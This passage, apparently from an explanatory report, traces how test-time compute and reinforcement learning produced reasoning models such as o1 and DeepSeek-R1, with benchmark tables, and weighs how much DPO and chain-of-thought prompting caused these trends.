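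Snell, Lee and colleagues, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, compared using extra computation to produce answers with using it for a larger model. On math problems that a small model could sometimes solve, extra computation at answer time let it beat a model 14 times as large. It helped much less on the hardest problems, where using a larger model worked better. They also found that choosing the method based on a problem's difficulty could make the extra computation more than four times as efficient as picking the best of many samples.

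With o1, announced in September 2024, OpenAI changed the training as well. It used reinforcement learning to train the model to write a long chain of thought before every answer. The model could find mistakes and try another approach while writing it. The table shows OpenAI's results as percentages.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one response | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
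| AIME 2024, vote over 64 responses | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, one response | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, vote over 64 responses | 56.1 | 78.3 | 78.0 |
| MATH, one response | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |

(The main text of the announcement gives GPT-4o's AIME average as 12%.) Voting over 64 responses raised GPT-4o's AIME score by about four points, whereas a single response from o1 scored 65 points higher than a single response from GPT-4o. Extra computation therefore helped far more when the model had learned to use it. When OpenAI sampled 1,000 responses from o1 and ranked them with a learned scoring function, o1's score reached 93%.

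OpenAI also published two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the computation used in training and one against the computation used to answer. Accuracy rose steadily in both, but the horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computation. If ten times as much computation raised accuracy from 40% to 60%, for instance, another tenfold increase might be needed to reach 80%. The charts don't show how much computation any given score required.

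The gains were mostly in the same areas as those from chain-of-thought prompting. Human judges preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin in data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not in some writing tasks.

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and published its method and weights, which let others study and copy this approach. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned through reinforcement learning without any SFT on worked solutions. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and reached 86.7% with a vote over 64 responses. Its responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no one had set a target length. The full R1, whose training included some SFT, scored 79.8% with one response, about the same as o1.

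As of late 2026, leading commercial models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 always reason before answering. The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider shift of emphasis from learning during training to learning while the model is in use.

Open models more often let the user switch reasoning off. In Apertus 1.5, a setting in the request turns reasoning on, which raises the 8B model's math scores by up to 20 points. DeepSeek-V4 has one mode without reasoning and two with it. Its developers produced these modes by training specialist models with different length penalties and different limits on how much text they could use.

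DeepSeek-V4's highest setting still relies on a prompt. The developers add an instruction to the start of the input that tells the model to break the problem down thoroughly and write out every intermediate step. This instruction is a much longer version of "Let's think step by step", and the system now supplies it instead of the user.

### Whether the methods caused the trends

There is strong evidence that DPO helped cause the move to simpler preference training, because developers named it and gave their reasons. Meta cited stability and computation, and the Allen Institute measured the reduction in computation. DPO also changed ideas about who could do this research. A few weeks after Rafailov and colleagues presented it at a conference, Andrew Ng wrote a letter titled *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*. He took DPO as proof that universities could still do leading work on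 language models without the computing power of large companies, and he pointed out that Mixtral was already using it.

But other methods also tried to avoid reinforcement learning. SLiC-HF appeared slightly earlier than DPO, and *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes DPO as "particularly popular" among several methods that learn directly from preferences. If DPO hadn't existed, developers might well have adopted one of the others. Zephyr also depended on a good open base model and a dataset that GPT-4 had scored. DPO probably sped up a change that these resources had made possible, and it largely determined which loss developers used.

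Chain-of-thought prompting is less directly connected to reasoning models. ARC Prize, which runs a competition on abstract puzzles, described o1 as the full realization of "let's think step by step", applied both during training and when the model answers. The evidence from *Tulu 3* and R1-Zero is more concrete, because in both cases a prompt produced the behaviour that training then strengthened. During reinforcement learning on GSM8K, Tulu 3's developers put eight worked examples before each problem so that the model would write a chain of thought, and then rewarded it for correct answers. R1-Zero's prompt told the model to write its reasoning before its answer.

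Reasoning models have other origins. Nye and colleagues were training models to write intermediate steps in 2021, before Wei and colleagues showed that a prompt could be enough. An interview page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, describes o1 as combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at the board game Go. Game-playing programs in that tradition had long used extra computation to choose better moves.

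Prompting also can't explain how long the chains became. R1-Zero's prompt stayed the same throughout training while its responses became many times longer, so the rewards must have caused the growth. Prompting probably contributed the starting behaviour and evidence that written steps were worth training for. Its influence on o1 is hard to judge because OpenAI hasn't published the training recipe and, apart from a few examples from o1-preview, hides the raw chains of thought from users.
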